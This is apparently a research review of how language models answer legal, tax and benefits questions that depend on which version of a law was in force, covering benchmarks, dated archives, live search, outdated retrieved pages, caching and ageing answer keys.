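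Without help, ChatGPT-5.1 reached the correct outcome on 40% of the questions, but many of those outcomes were probably luck, since none of its answers had fully correct reasoning. Many of the questions have a yes-or-no answer, so guessing would get about half of those right. The reviewers had also rejected questions with the same result under both versions of the law, so a model that correctly applied the old rule would usually reach the wrong result. Claude scored lower partly because it declined to answer 22 questions. That was reasonable, because the researchers had told the models to rely only on the legal texts provided, and in this condition there were none.

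Even with the archive, only about half the answers had fully correct reasoning. A tenant who only wants to know whether an email is enough might not mind, but a lawyer would have to rework many of the answers.

Web search helped Claude much more than ChatGPT. Neither model was required to search, and Prior and colleagues don't report how often either did. Making search compulsory might have closed much of the gap if ChatGPT-5.1 seldom searched, but would have changed little if it searched and found outdated pages. The 47% is therefore weak evidence of how well a carefully configured search system could perform.

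### Questions about earlier law

The other 197 German questions are about events governed by an older version of the law. Of these, 113 depend on a single provision and 84 on several, as the auditor's case does. Prior and colleagues tested newer models on these questions. DeepSeek v3.2 had no search tool of its own, so they gave it snippets from Google. The table shows how often each model got the outcome fully right, with a range where embedding search and the table-of-contents method gave different results.

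| Model | Provisions needed | Unaided | Web search | Dated archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.2 | One | 50% | 47% | 73% |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | Several | 43% | 39% | 57–62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | One | 35% | 64% | 79–81% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Several | 26% | 64% | 74–79% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | One | 37% | 40% | 44–50% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | Several | 27% | 30% | 39–45% |

Live search did best with Claude Opus 4.5. Search raised the model's score by 28 points on single-provision questions and 38 points on the others, and the archive beat search by only about 10 to 18 points. That margin is still large for legal advice, but much smaller than the 36 points for ChatGPT-5.1 on recent changes.

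ChatGPT-5.2 got slightly fewer outcomes right with search than without it. But search raised its share of fully correct reasoning on single-provision questions from 12% to 26%, so probably fewer of its correct outcomes were luck. With the archive it often declined to answer, which is much better for a benefits office than a confident wrong answer if the question then goes to a person. In one run it declined to answer 20 of the 84 questions that involved several provisions, and got 75% of the remaining 64 right.

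DeepSeek v3.2 did poorly even with the archive. The date filter had already removed the versions of the law that didn't apply, so the model presumably chose the wrong provisions or answered from memory instead of using the text it had.

Web search also did worse on older law. When Prior and colleagues split the questions at 30 October 2014, the midpoint of their date range, answers with web search scored 0.20 to 0.24 points lower (out of 1) for the earlier period. The unaided and archive answers showed no significant difference. The researchers attribute the drop to search engines' tendency to favor recent pages, though there may also be few pages about rules that lapsed more than a decade ago. The auditor's case dates from March 2020, so it would be among the easier ones for web search.

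### Exact figures from French tax law

The French results look far more decisive. Cymbler and colleagues asked eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, 209 questions about what a tax figure was on a given date. Under their strict measure, an answer counted only if it contained the right article number and the exact figure.

| What the model had | Average strict accuracy |
|---|---|
| Its memory | 3.0% |
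| The current text of the right article | 2.7% |
| A dated archive, with a program finding the article | 98.3% |
| The applicable version of the right article | 99.1% |

The choice of model hardly mattered once models had the archive. Gemma 3 27B, a fairly small open model, got 95.2% with it, while GPT-5.5, the best model answering from memory, got 12.0%. Having to find the article lowered the score by only 0.8 points, because the system missed very few.

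But the low scores largely result from how the researchers chose the questions. They removed any question that one of the models answered correctly in any of four attempts. They also used a program to screen out questions whose answer still appeared in the current text, which left only one such question among the 209. A model that had only the current text therefore had almost no chance of answering correctly, as Cymbler and colleagues point out. The 2.7% score measures performance when the current text doesn't contain the answer, but not how often a tax adviser faces that situation.

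The high scores are more informative, since the screening didn't guarantee that the models would do well when given the right version. They are still probably higher than an ordinary user would see, because every question had a date and most named the article. Almost half the questions were about local business and housing taxes, including 34 on one article. The models only had to look up a single figure rather than work through a legal argument, which may be why scores with the French archive came close to 100% while fully correct reasoning in the German test stayed around 50% or below. Other researchers can rescore the published answers, but they can't rerun the complete system without its proprietary search program.

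The French study compares a dated archive with a database of current law and doesn't test live search. Someone who favours live search could agree that such a database is inadequate for past years and still point out that the open web contains old figures, including the French research institute's table of past corporate tax rates. Cymbler and colleagues cite a related test, *OfficeQA Pro*, on figures in nearly a century of US Treasury bulletins. Leading models got less than 5% right from memory, 12% with web access and 34.1% when they could search the bulletins directly. Those questions may have been harder in other ways, but the results suggest that web access alone wouldn't have brought the French scores close to 98%.

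### When the amendment may not matter

The Thai study *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) provides a check on these large effects because it includes questions whether or not a later amendment changed the answer. Its 1,670 questions come from court decisions. Thirteen open-weight models received the sections each court had relied on, once in the wording in force on the date of the decision and once in the current wording. Language models then graded the answers from 0 to 10 using the Thai Bar Council's marking scheme.

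In a 2014 case, an insured woman had died without a spouse, children, parents or a named beneficiary, and her sister claimed a lump sum from the Social Security Fund. The court rejected the claim because the law did not list siblings among the heirs. A 2015 amendment added them. When given the current text, a model answered that the sister could receive the money, but it correctly answered that she couldn't when given the older text.

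Most questions were less sensitive to the version. The older text raised the average score by 0.25 points where the legislature had amended a section and by 0.01 where nothing had changed. The whole gain on amended law came from 428 questions where the rule itself had changed, whose average score rose by 0.45 points. On another 331, only the wording had changed, and the older text made no difference. For example, a section on divorce used to divide marital property equally between "the man and the woman" and now divides it equally between the spouses, so either version gives the right answer to a question about the shares.

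The gain was 0.79 points for repealed law. Those cases had no current text to give the model, so the comparison was between the right text and no text. A model with web access might have found the repealed act.

Akarajaradwong and colleagues also let the models search for the sections themselves. In this setup, replacing an index of current law with one filtered by date raised scores by only 0.11 points on amended law and 0.47 on repealed law. Even with the dated index, searches found the sections the court had used only 48% of the time, and some weaker models hardly searched. Muse Glimmer, the best of the 13 models, searched often and gained 0.32 points on amended law and 1.51 on repealed law.

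The dated index added about 0.2 points on average across all the questions. Switching from the open model Gemma 4 26B to Muse Glimmer added about 0.8 points, even with the current index. A firm whose work resembled these questions might therefore gain more from a better model than from adding dates to its database. It could also do both, and the better models generally gained more from the right version of the law.

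The Thai study's archive returns the law in force when the court decided, but courts often apply the law in force when the events happened. Its index of current law is a database of statutes, so the test doesn't cover live search. The researchers also tested 33 models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and three Gemini 4 models, on a smaller set of questions, and the best scored 7.78 out of 10. But the runs that supplied legal texts used only the law in force on the decision date, so they don't measure how much the newest models' scores would fall with current law.

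### Knowing a version and applying it

Supplying the text of the older rules should solve most of the problem if models fail because they don't know those rules, but the text alone may not be enough if they know the rules and don't apply them.

Models have trouble recalling which version of a law applied on a given date. *LexKairos* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models the name of a Chinese law and a date, and asked which version was then in force. The models could not look anything up. Gemini 3 Flash did best, with 60.6% correct, followed by GPT-5.4 with 60.0%. In about 85% of the errors, the model named the right law but the wrong version, for example by leaving out "2009 Amendment". When *LexKairos* instead named a version and asked whether it was in force on a certain date, the best models got about 93% right.

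Recognising a version is easier still, but a model that recognises the right version may not apply it. Huang and colleagues tested nine models on disputes that Chinese courts decided between 2022 and 2024, after the Civil Code had replaced several older statutes. The models read the facts and the plaintiff's claims, but not the court's reasoning, and had to name the applicable provisions and their versions. The score, from 0 to 1, compares the model's list with the court's. If the court relied on two old provisions and the model named one correctly but gave the new version of the other, the model would score 0.5.

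All nine models scored above 0.70 when the Civil Code governed and below 0.25 when an older law did. Between 69% and 94% of their errors came from applying the new code to cases under the old law. Yet the same models were right 88–100% of the time when asked whether a provision came from the code or the older statute. So a model could tell the old and new inheritance rules apart and still use the wrong one in an actual dispute. One question was about the old rule, under which only a dead child's descendants could take that child's share. The Civil Code extends this to the children of a dead brother or sister.

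Huang and colleagues later ran newer models on the same task. The table compares them with three of the original nine models and gives a range for different reasoning settings.

| Model | Older law governs | Civil Code governs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.28–0.32 | 0.67–0.72 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.33–0.41 | 0.68–0.74 |

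These results give some support for waiting for better models. Claude Opus went from almost never applying the older law to applying it in a fair number of cases. But its score fell on cases under the Civil Code, so part of the change may be that it now chooses old law more often, whatever the case. More thinking didn't reliably help, and GPT-5.6 Sol did better on older law at its low setting than at its maximum.

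A short reminder helped some models more than upgrading to a newer release did. When the researchers told the original models to consider when the events happened and whether the law applied retroactively, without saying which law to choose, Gemini 3.1 Pro rose to about 0.50 on older law. GPT-5.4 rose to 0.42 at its high setting, but Claude Opus 4.6 reached only about 0.1. The newer models haven't been tested with the reminder. It is easy to add to a chatbot's instructions, so a fair test of live search should include it.

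Missing knowledge can't explain the errors in the Korean test, because the model was told about the legal change. *CALRK-Bench* (Jung, Yoon and Cho, 2026) described a judgment and the change in the law, then asked the model which of four combinations of dates for the act and the trial would lead to the same result. Guessing would get 25% right. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 got 60% right when the new rule governed but only 5% when the old one did. With high reasoning, it got 77% and 49%. Gemini 3 Flash did better even at a low setting, with 82% and 72%.

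More thinking clearly helped in the Korean study but rarely in the Chinese one, perhaps because the Korean question is itself about dates. Similarly, the reminder in the Chinese study helped mainly the reasoning versions of the models. Extra thinking seems to help once a model is considering which law applied at the time, but it doesn't reliably lead the model to consider that.

This matters for live search, which can easily return the wrong version. Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026), in *Time Present and Time Past*, tested nine models on 3,050 questions about Bangladeshi customs rules. The best model averaged 68.5%, but when the prompt contained a version that didn't govern the question, the best result was 26.7%. An archive with the right date can exclude such versions before they reach the model, so the model doesn't have to reject them.

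### Training a search agent to use dates

Developers can train a model to take dates into account instead of adding a reminder. Fan and colleagues did this with their agent, a small open model that searches both the web and a dated archive. In their tests, it wrote 502 search queries that mentioned a date, while other search agents built on the same model wrote between 97 and 227.

The agent's accuracy is harder to attribute to training alone. When asked to recite an article as it stood in a given year, the agent scored 96.7 out of 100 for matching the wording. DeepSeek-V3.2, a far larger model working from memory, scored 63.3, and the best of the other search agents scored 54.0. But an agent with an archive can copy the article from it. On the other six legal tasks, the agent averaged 49.1, barely above DeepSeek's 48.4. It did beat the other search agents on those tasks by a wide margin,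 so training and the archive together helped with more than copying.

Fan and colleagues also trained a version with web search but no archive. Its reward levelled off at 0.469, compared with 0.561 for the complete system. This suggests that training couldn't fully make up for the missing archive, although reward during training isn't the same as accuracy on new questions.

In one of the paper's examples, the agent used both sources to resolve an inheritance dispute from 2001 to 2004. It had to decide whether an audio-recorded will could override a notarised one. From a web search, it learned that the Civil Code had changed the priority of notarised wills in 2021, so the date of the dispute mattered. It then found the text of the older Inheritance Law in the archive and correctly concluded that the notarised will prevailed. The agents it was compared with applied the Civil Code and reached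 the opposite result.

### An experiment that could settle the dispute

None of these studies compares today's best search agents with a dated archive on questions not selected for difficulty. The German test comes closest, but several generations of models have appeared since, and its reviewers kept only questions where the version of the law mattered.

A better test would start with real questions in the order they arrived at places such as a tax helpline, a benefits office and a law firm. The researchers would not filter out easy questions, questions that models can answer from memory or questions that no amendment has affected. They would also keep the original wording, so many questions would have no article number and some would have no date. Experts would then write the answer key and record the as-of date and the applicable version of the law for each question.

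The test would have to be large. If one question in 20 depends on an older or very recent version of the law, a test with 200 questions would contain only about ten such questions. A test with 4,000 would contain about 200, enough to measure a large difference reasonably well. The researchers should report those questions separately, because even the 36-point gap between web search and the archive for ChatGPT-5.1 would then change overall accuracy by only 1.8 points, and an average could hide a failure that costs a client like G-GmbH €200,000.

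Each model would answer every question several times under four conditions:

1. Ordinary web search, with the model deciding when to use it.
2. Compulsory search of official sites, with a reminder to consider the date of the events.
3. A dated archive, with the system working out the date itself.
4. The archive and web search together.

The second condition matters because it gives live search its best chance. In the third, the researchers shouldn't supply the as-of date, because working it out is part of the task. They should score the outcome, the reasoning and the version separately. They could also use de Martim's criterion that a system should either return the text in force on the date or state that there was none. For example, if someone asks about the new US deduction for tips in tax year 2024, the system should say that it didn't exist yet.

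The researchers should also save every query the model ran and every page it opened. If the model never found the applicable version, better search or an archive might help. If it had that version and still applied the newer rule, the developers would need to change how the model chooses between versions or have an expert check the choice.

If compulsory search scored within a point or two of the archive even on the version-dependent questions, live search would be enough. If it came that close only on questions about this year's law, a firm advising on old audits, tax returns or contracts would still need the archive. The combined condition would show whether such a firm should also keep web search or whether the extra pages lead the model back to the current rule.

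## What happens when the retrieved page is out of date?

Developers add retrieval to correct a model's outdated knowledge, but an old page can also introduce errors. Even when a question is about current law and the model would have answered correctly without retrieval, the page can lead it to give a rule that no longer applies.

*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) tested this with 317 "knowledge reversals", cases in which official sources once supported one answer and now support another. Of these, 87 were in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in platform policy. A typical legal reversal is the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, which ended four decades of judicial deference to federal agencies. For each reversal, the researchers prepared one short document with the current answer and one with the old answer. Every old answer was once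 correct, so none of the documents was a fabrication.

Their main measure is the share of a model's correct answers that an outdated document overturns:

P = correct answers that become wrong with the outdated document / all answers that are correct without a document

Questions that the model gets wrong without a document don't count, so P isolates the harm that the document does.

In medicine, the mildest prompt contained only the old recommendation and its year, with no instruction to trust it. Still, 30% of Llama-3.1-8B's 53 correct answers and 37% of Qwen2.5-7B's 51 became wrong. When the prompt also included an instruction to follow the document if it conflicted with the model's prior knowledge, these figures rose to 66% and 75%. That instruction made 19 more answers wrong for each model and corrected none.

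Developers have good reason to tell a model to rely only on the texts it is given, because they want answers to come from sources rather than memory. Prior and colleagues gave their models this instruction for legal texts. It is sensible when a date filter has already chosen the texts, but risky when the corpus contains expired pages.

The next table shows P when the prompt included the instruction and described the outdated document as "most current". Ahmed and colleagues don't say which prompt GPT-5.5 received.

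| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76% | 62% | 35% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85% | 61% | 25% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66% | 20% | 29% | 42% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 91% | 35% | 17% | 41% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 26% | 11% | 13% |

After retrieving an outdated page, GPT-5.5 failed 74 of the 83 medical questions it had previously answered correctly, so knowing the right answer did little to prevent errors. The same happened with only 12 of 46 legal questions. The samples outside medicine are small, but the medical result shouldn't be used to predict its performance on tax or benefits questions.

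The models followed good documents just as readily. Given the current medical document and the same instruction, six open models answered 86 or 87 of the 87 questions correctly and corrected 97–100% of the answers they had got wrong without it. They didn't reliably distinguish valid documents from expired ones.

### The same document before and after it expires

Current and outdated documents recommend different things, so a comparison between them doesn't show whether a model pays attention to dates. Ahmed and colleagues therefore took 50 reversals for which official sources clearly identify when the old rule stopped applying. They gave each model the same old document twice, once with a question date before the rule expired and once with a date after it. The model had to choose between the old and the new answer. The second measure is the difference between the two conditions:

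G = share of old answers while the document is valid − share of old answers after it has expired

G is 1 for a model that always switches at the right time and 0 for one that ignores the question date. If a model chose the old answer 48 times out of 50 before the expiry and 42 times out of 50 after it, G would be 0.96 − 0.84 = 0.12.

| Model | Dates only | End of validity in a sentence | End of validity in a small table |
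|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

With dates alone, the two large models switched to the new answer in only six and seven of the 50 cases. When the prompt stated when the old rule stopped applying, they switched in 47 to 50.

Faulty reasoning explains only part of the poor results with dates alone, because a document's date doesn't show whether its rule has since changed. France's 33.33% corporate tax rate stayed correct for 25 years, so a model that rejected every old source would also make mistakes. A model that hasn't learned of a change can't infer it from the document's date and the question's date, but it can easily compare the question's date with an expiry date.

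The test also made the expiry date more useful than it would usually be, because there were only two options. A model could choose the new answer by ruling out the expired one, but in ordinary use it would still have to find the new figure. All four models belong to families from 2024, and newer ones may make better use of plain dates.

Asking a model whether a document is outdated doesn't solve the problem either. In a separate experiment, Llama-3.1-8B classified all 87 outdated medical documents as superseded, but also 39 of the 87 current ones. When it later answered questions with the outdated documents and an instruction to follow them, it still lost 35 of 53 correct answers.

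### What a label should contain

The date when a text stops being valid should appear next to it, where the model can read it. Suppose someone asks about an audit in 2022 and the system retrieves the old version of section 323 of the German Commercial Code. A publication date would help little. The label "in force until 30 June 2021, then replaced by a version with a limit of €1.5 million" would be better, because it shows that the €1 million limit has expired and gives the new one. In the G-GmbH case, where the auditor signed the opinion in March 2020, the same label would confirm that the old limit applies.

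The label should also give the start date, so that the model doesn't apply a future rule too early. The prompt should state the as-of date. An archive that filters by validity window removes expired text before it reaches the model, but labels are still useful for commentary and guidance, and for questions with several relevant dates.

Labels have to be accurate. When the models were not told to follow the document, labeling an outdated one "most current" raised Qwen2.5-7B's losses from 37% to 61% but made little difference to Llama-3.1-8B. "Current" is a poor label anyway, because it becomes false when the rule changes unless someone edits the page. An end date stays true, but someone usually has to add it after the change, because the original author seldom knows when the rule will change.

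### Old and new pages together

In these labelling tests the model saw only one document, but a search usually returns several. Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *HoH*, found that including a current page among the results often doesn't correct the old one. They compared monthly copies of Wikipedia to find facts that had changed and tested three open models on 10,000 questions about them. Each passage had a last-modified time, and the prompt gave today's date and told the models to prefer the most current information.

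Even when the search found the current passage, adding an outdated one reduced performance by at least 20%. A correct answer scored one point, admitting uncertainty scored zero, and a wrong answer scored minus one. Finding only outdated passages was worse than finding nothing relevant, because models that would otherwise have said they didn't know gave confident wrong answers. The models tested date from 2024, so the size of the effect may have changed.

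*Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Li, Khondaker and colleagues, 2026) tested models by mixing one correct document with outdated, false and irrelevant ones. The questions were about invented companies, so the models couldn't answer from memory. Three small models got 11–18% right with five documents and 7–11% with ten. The models saw a document's date only if the text mentioned it, so they often had little basis for choosing. The test also doesn't separate the harm from outdated documents from the harm from false ones.

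Their method gives more weight to documents that seem to contain enough information to answer the question. It raised the best score with five documents to 21.5%. But an expired tax page also seems to contain the answer, so the method can't replace information about whether a page is still valid.

A firm might also keep its old text and add a correction beside it. Shepard (2026) tested this in *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory*, using text that a model had already processed and stored. Storing processed text saves computing time when many people ask about the same material. Each text contained one outdated fact, which a separate sentence corrected. Shepard kept only questions that the model, Llama-3.1-8B, answered incorrectly from the old text and correctly from a fully corrected version.

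When given a single correction, the model used it only about a third of the time on questions that required combining two facts. Pasting the old text and the correction into a fresh prompt worked no better, so the stored format wasn't the cause. When the model received the correction as one of 512 updates, it used the right one less than a tenth of the time.

This is a good argument for consolidated texts. A corpus that contains an old statute and the amending act has the necessary information, but the model has to apply the edits itself, much as in Shepard's test. If a firm can't update the text immediately, it can at least add a correction that repeats the question it answers. The model used corrections worded this way more than nine times out of ten, but it also accepted false ones 88% of the time, so someone would have to check each correction before adding it.

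### Ranking by recency

Many developers try to keep old pages away from the model by ranking newer ones higher. Like Xu's method, the formula in Grofsky's *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG* (2025) combines similarity with a recency score that halves at regular intervals:

score = α × similarity + (1 − α) × 0.5^(age / half-life)

The weight α is 0.7 by default, and the half-life is 14 days.

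This formula can easily choose the wrong version for a past year. Suppose someone asks on 1 January 2023 which standard rate of French corporate tax applied to a financial year that opened in January 2018. One page, dated 1 January 2018, gives the correct 33⅓% and has a similarity of 0.82. Another, dated 1 January 2022, gives 25% and has a similarity of 0.80. With a half-life of one year, the scores are:

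- 2018 page: 0.7 × 0.82 + 0.3 × 0.5⁵ = 0.583
- 2022 page: 0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.5¹ = 0.710

The system picks 25%. To rank first, the 2018 page would need a similarity score about 0.20 higher than the newer page's, which is unlikely when the two differ in little more than the rate and the year. With the default half-life of 14 days, both recency scores would be practically zero, so the formula would not favor the newer page.

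Grofsky handles past dates separately, by first removing every document dated after the as-of date. That would fix this example, but a document's date isn't always the date its rule takes effect. The French finance act of December 2017, with its 25% rate for 2022, would pass a filter for January 2018.

Recency ranking isn't fully reliable for current questions either. In a collection of 4,500 software vulnerability descriptions, the best settings put the newest relevant item in the top ten for three of five queries, while similarity alone did so for none. The default settings worked perfectly on artificial security logs but failed completely on a large set of login records until Grofsky adjusted them.

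Measuring a page's age from the year in the question, instead of from today, should work better for questions about past law. Agarwal, Kumar and Kumar (2026), in *Adaptive Temporal Retrieval for Time-Sensitive Question Answering*, tested a ranker of this kind on 500 questions about facts that change over time. It found text matching the answer for 23.4% of them, compared with 29.6% for a system that selected documents within a date window. The window system also used an extra model to reorder the search results, so the difference in how the systems handled dates may not explain the whole gap.

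Ahmed and colleagues tried recency ranking on their reversals, with one current and two outdated documents for each question. Their re-ranker, a program that reorders search results, gave equal weight to similarity and recency, plus a small bonus for wording that explicitly mentioned a replacement. With accurate dates, it reduced P, the share of correct answers that outdated documents overturned, by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points in tests with two models in law and medicine. For GPT-4o in law, P fell from 70% to 61%, but it stayed above 50% in all four tests.

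The benefit also depended on good dates. Without them, results ranged from 4.0 points better to 1.1 points worse, and no change was statistically significant. With wrong dates, the re-ranker never chose the current document and did worse than ordinary similarity search.

### Stored results that expire

An outdated page can also reach the model after the official site has corrected it. Searching takes time and costs money, so many systems keep a cache, a store of earlier results that they reuse for later questions. Mansoor, Ahmad and Yoon (2026), in *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs*, estimate the risk that a stored result has expired:

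risk = 1 − 0.5^(k × age / half-life)

Researchers fetched web pages repeatedly over a week to estimate how fast different kinds of information change. The half-life was 16 days for corporate and policy facts but three hours for fast-changing information such as live scores and prices. The risk that a stored item is out of date also depends on a factor k, which makes the risk grow faster for a finished answer (k = 1.5) than for a list of links (1.2) or the text of a page (1). The system reuses an answer only while its risk is at most 10%, links up to 20% and page text up to 35%. It would reuse an answer about policy for about a day and a half. After that, it could still reuse the links for a few days while writing a new answer.

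In a test with day-old results, 14.9% of the results reused by a cache with fixed expiry times were outdated, compared with 3.3% for the formula. A small neural network that also considered the type of answer and how often the website changed reduced this to 0.1%, while still avoiding 97% of searches. These figures count a result as outdated if the page changed at all, but a language model judged that only 34.3% of the changes affected the answer. However, the network reused far fewer results on two other sets of questions, so its performance may depend heavily on its training data.

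A half-life also suits the law poorly, because many rules change on known dates rather than at random. Suppose a cache stores an answer about "this year's" tax allowance on 31 December. A day later, the formula gives a risk of about 6%, low enough to reuse the answer even though a new tax year has begun. Answers about tax and benefits would be safer if they expired at the start of each tax year and whenever an amendment changed a provision they rely on. The cache would then have to record each answer's as-of date and the provisions it relies on.

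Commercial search services already reuse old pages. For *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) had AI services read test pages between September and November 2026, then changed the pages and asked about them again. OpenAI's service began to give updated answers after about 30 minutes, but Anthropic's and xAI's still gave outdated ones after a day or more. About 60% of OpenAI's answers were outdated even after its service had fetched the new page. Websites can specify how long others may reuse a page, but the three services largely did not follow these limits. Google's service was almost always up to date in a related test with public web pages.

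Using a day-old copy of a page hardly matters when the rule has been in force for months. But on 30 October 2024, when Britain's new capital gains tax rates took effect, a copy of the official page from the day before would have shown the rate for a higher-rate taxpayer as 20% instead of 24%.

### How often does this happen in use?

*Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) provides the most relevant evidence on everyday use. It tested models on 225 facts that had changed after the models were trained. GPT-5.6 Luna, a small commercial model with its own web search, answered 93.5% of direct questions correctly, far better than the results with deliberately outdated documents would suggest. The facts ranged from sport to drug labels and company finances, but didn't include tax or benefits rules.

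Luna opened no page in 53.6% of its searches and relied on the short extracts in the search results. In one case from August 2026, it searched PayPal's own website and cited an outdated article there to confirm that Alex Chriss was the chief executive, although Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March. Limiting searches to official sites would not have prevented this error.

Walters and colleagues also gave Luna and six open-model setups identical search results. Answers were outdated 6.4% of the time when the model opened no page and 1.3% of the time when it opened and cited one. The models chose when to open a page, so differences between the questions may explain part of this gap. But on 50 claims about sport, one open model endorsed the outdated claim 14 times when it had to search for the page and never when the page was already in the prompt. Requiring models to open the page therefore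 seems worthwhile, as long as the page is current.

These studies don't show how often outdated pages make answers about tax, benefits or regulation wrong. That depends on how often such pages reach the model and how often they then turn a correct answer into a wrong one. If outdated pages reached the model in 5% of questions and made 30% of those answers wrong, they would make 1.5% of all answers wrong.

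To measure both rates, a provider would have to sample real questions and save the exact text that the model received, because the live page may have changed since. Experts would then mark each passage as valid or expired on the question's as-of date. *Navigating the Shift* (2026) describes how to estimate the age of cited pages from their code and visible text. This could help experts find suspicious pages, but they would still have to check the law, since an old page may be correct and a recent one wrong.

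The researchers should rerun each question without any pages, with the pages as retrieved, with the expired pages removed, and with the expired pages kept but labelled with their end dates. They should count both the wrong answers that retrieval corrects and the correct answers it overturns, because a system that does some harm can still be better than a model without search. If most of the harm occurs when the search finds no current page, the provider should improve its search or its corpus. If outdated pages often mislead the model even when a current page is present, the provider needs to remove or label them, and the labelled runs will show whether labels are enough.

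## Can a factuality check notice that the facts have changed?

A factuality check is any test, by a program, a model or a person, of whether an answer is true. Researchers need an answer key to count how often outdated pages make a system's answers wrong, but the key can also go out of date. A check that uses an outdated key can rank a worse system above a better one, and nobody can tell this from the score alone.

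Suppose a test has 100 questions, and the rules behind ten of them have changed since experts wrote the answer key. Model A answers 85 of the 90 unchanged questions correctly and gives the new rule on the other ten. Model B answers 88 of the 90 correctly but gives the old rule on the other ten.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 90 unchanged questions | 85 | 88 |
| Correct on the ten changed questions | 10 | 0 |
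| True score | 95 | 88 |
| Score with the old key | 85 | 98 |

A firm that relied on this test would choose B. If it were already using B and tried A, it would think accuracy had fallen by 13 points when it had risen by seven. Deleting the ten questions wouldn't solve the problem, because A would then score 94% and B 98%. A is better only on the rules that changed, so someone has to correct the ten answer keys.

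### How far popular benchmarks have aged

Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, measured this effect in five widely used sets of general-knowledge questions. One of them, SelfAware, dates from 2023 and gives China as the most populous country, so a model that answers India loses a point. The researchers had a language model pick out the time-sensitive questions, whose answers are factual but can change. In July 2025 a search program looked up the current answers, and the researchers compared these with the keys and with the replies of eight models. They defined three measures, all of which cover only the time-sensitive questions:

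- **Dataset Drift Score:** the share of questions whose key differs from the current answer.
- **Evaluation Misleading Rate:** the share of questions on which a model gives the current answer but the key differs.
- **Temporal Alignment Gap:** the share of a model's replies that match the current answer, minus the share that match the key.

If all 100 questions in the example above were time-sensitive, the drift score would be 10%. The misleading rate would be 10% for A and 0% for B, and the gap would be +10 points for A (95 − 85) and −10 points for B (88 − 98).

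| Benchmark | Year | Time-sensitive questions | Drift score | Misleading rate, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 2.2% | 37.1% | 9.2–19.9% |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 13.8% | 63.8% | 7.6–17.1% |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 10.2% | 24.2% | 9.5–24.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 19.6% | 36.9% | 8.1–23.1% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 11.2% | 28.3% | 10.5–22.5% |

GPT-4o-mini had the highest misleading rate on four of the five benchmarks and the second highest on the other. It also gave the current answer more often than any other model, so more of its correct answers could conflict with the old keys. Across all models and benchmarks, the alignment gap was positive in 70% of cases, meaning the models' answers usually matched the current facts more often than they matched the key.

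Supporting texts in a benchmark can become outdated too. Each BoolQ question comes with a passage, and adding it changed GPT-4o-mini's gap from +4.4 points to −14.9. BoolQ tests reading, so models are meant to follow the passage, but their scores are then weak evidence of whether they know the current facts.

One of the paper's peer reviewers calculated that only 0.82% to 8.77% of all the questions in each benchmark were outdated, because most aren't time-sensitive. Jiang and colleagues replied that this understates the problem, since models regularly lost points for correct answers. Their figures imply that GPT-4o-mini lost about 0.4 to 4.5 points on a whole benchmark. That loss may be tolerable in a general-knowledge quiz, but it could be much larger in a tax test, where most questions may be time-sensitive.

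The reviewers also objected that the paper proposed no remedy and relied heavily on language models, with few human checks. People checked 105 of the answers the search program found, and about 90% were accurate, so search errors probably explain some of the apparent drift. Some keys may also have been wrong from the start. In their reply, Jiang and colleagues gave the example of a BoolQ question about whether people have to pay to use ITV Hub, a British streaming service. The key is "true", but the passage only describes a paid version without adverts.

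BoolQ's drift score is also hard to reconcile with the paper's other results. GPT-4o-mini gave the current answer to 77.8% of the time-sensitive questions, including 17.1% where the answer key differed. On the other 60.7%, the key matched the current answer, so it wasn't outdated. So at most 39.3% of the keys could be outdated, well below the reported 63.8%. The study makes a good case that old keys distort scores, but its drift scores are only a rough guide to how many keys are outdated.

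### What LLM judges do with an incomplete record

Developers can also have a second language model, called an LLM judge, check an answer for outdated sources before the user sees it. They often give the judge an amendment record, a list of which document replaced which and when the change took effect. These records usually have gaps, so a useful judge would also detect replacements missing from the record.

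*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* tested this on 48 replaced internet standards. These are numbered technical documents, and their publisher keeps an exact index of replacements, so the researchers didn't have to write an answer key themselves. Every question asked which document specified a certain subject on a given date. For each replacement, the researchers prepared four answers:

| Document cited in the answer | Date in the question | Correct? |
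|---|---|---|
| The replaced document | After its replacement | No |
| Its successor | The same date | Yes |
| The replaced document | Before its replacement | Yes |
| A different document that a newer one updated without replacing | After the update | Yes |

The third answer identifies judges that flag old documents without comparing dates, and the fourth identifies judges that treat any newer document on the same subject as a replacement.

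The judges saw the titles, dates and summaries of both documents, but the researchers had removed any sentence in the summaries that mentioned the replacement. An error counted as caught only if the judge said that the cited document had been replaced. This rule made a large difference because judges often objected for other reasons. Claude Opus 4.5 objected to 19 of the 48 answers that cited the successor, but never on the ground that the document was out of date. In an earlier trial where Gemini 3.1 Pro saw only the citation, it objected to all 24 wrong answers but gave the right reason for only 11.

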